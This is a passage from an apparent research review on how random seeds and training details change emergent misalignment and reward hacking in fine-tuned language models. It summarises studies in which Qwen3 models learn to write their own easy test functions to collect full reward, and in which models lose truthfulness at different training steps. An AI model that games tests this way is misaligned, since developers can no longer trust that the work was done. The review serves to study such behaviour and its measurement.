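Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. This doesn't prove that the seed changed the behaviour of those three, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. The other seven models showed no effect with either seed, but two runs without the effect are compatible with a true rate as high as 78%.

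The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

The difference between seeds was more striking on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful around step 12 of 40, before it had made any progress on the coding task. With the other, it was still as truthful as its control at step 32, after learning 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base also lost truthfulness early with one seed and late with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein describe these as two patterns of learning. Both models showed both patterns,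 so the pattern can't be a fixed property of the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can cause similar variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training increased harmfulness in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of instructions and responses, scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. Part of that difference comes from randomness in sampling the answers.

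Small changes to the training data can also affect behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved training examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed a superficial difference between the examples without changing their meaning, further training could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

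Few studies repeat the reinforcement stage with several seeds and then measure unintended behaviour. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did both in *SimHack*, a study of *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on programming problems. In the main experiments, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so the model could write its own version that was too easy to pass. A solution earned the full reward by passing either the real tests or the model's own.

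The researchers defined the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times with each of eight recipes, changing only the seed within a recipe. They then repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 24% on average, with averages for individual recipes ranging from 0% to 45%.

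The 0% probably comes from a recipe in which hacking never took over, because the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. If onset steps are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation between single runs of about 40% of the mean. For example, if the average onset were step 200, a developer who stopped training at step 120 would find hacking already dominant in about 16% of runs. This spread is considerable, but it can't be compared directly with a spread in test scores because it measures the timing of a behaviour.

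The loophole is a structural flaw in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, since it rewards hacking in every run. Chance affects how soon the model finds the hack and training reinforces it. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make the onset of hacking earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the loophole early. Changing the order of the problems also had a large effect. With the four orders they selected to delay hacking, the onset was on average 97% later than with four ordinary orders. The starting model's rate of hacking did not reliably predict the onset.

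### Whether a shared start keeps behaviour close

A shared starting checkpoint should limit how much fine-tuning runs differ. In the example with two weights, all runs would end at the same solution if they started from the same weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this after supervised fine-tuning. It used different learning schedules to look for solutions that fitted the narrow task equally well but were better aligned in general, and found no strong examples. The starting model's internal activations on the test prompts also predicted how aligned its answers would be after training. Much of the outcome therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the data, although the search may have missed other solutions.

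Reinforcement learning may disturb a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six general benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. This suggests that reinforcement learning runs stay closer to the starting model, and so to each other. But the evidence is again an average score, which could stay the same even if individual answers changed.

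A KL penalty could also keep runs close together, but a weak one does little to prevent a rare behaviour from becoming common. Suppose the starting model hacks in one answer out of 1,000, and training raises this to half of all answers. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.8$$

Deng and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.001 in most runs, so in the standard objective the change would subtract about 0.003 units of reward. Passing the tests by hacking added 3 units. GRPO rescales rewards, which alters the exact trade-off, but the penalty is still tiny by comparison. Their runs started from the same model and had a KL penalty, yet the onset of hacking still varied widely. A much stronger penalty might keep the runs closer together, but it would also limit how much they could learn.

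### What an evaluation describes

An evaluation measures one trained model, which may be enough for a developer about to release that model. If the developer retrains it with the same training procedure, the old result may not hold for the new model. How reliably it holds depends on how much the behaviour varies between repeated runs. Researchers who claim that a training procedure causes or prevents misalignment need repeated runs from the start, because their claim covers every model the procedure might produce.

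*SHARD* (2026), which proposes a method for making models both safe and helpful, sampled answers five times from each of two trained models because retraining with several seeds was too expensive. It acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance from supervised training was about twice the sampling variance. At that ratio, even unlimited testing of a single model would remove only a third of the total variance.

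*DACE* (2026) trains an attacking and a defending model against each other and compares the result with an earlier method, MAGIC. Three seeds per method were enough to tell the two methods apart on harmful HarmBench requests written to get around a model's safeguards. Their scores differed by 2.9 points, or more than six standard errors, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.13. The differences on harmless requests and on following instructions were too small to rank the methods. The repeated runs covered only one of the three models in the study.

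Repeated runs also need tests that distinguish kinds of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved badly in different ways. The study compared models and datasets rather than seeds, but two runs of one recipe with different seeds could differ in the same way, and a single misalignment score would not show it.
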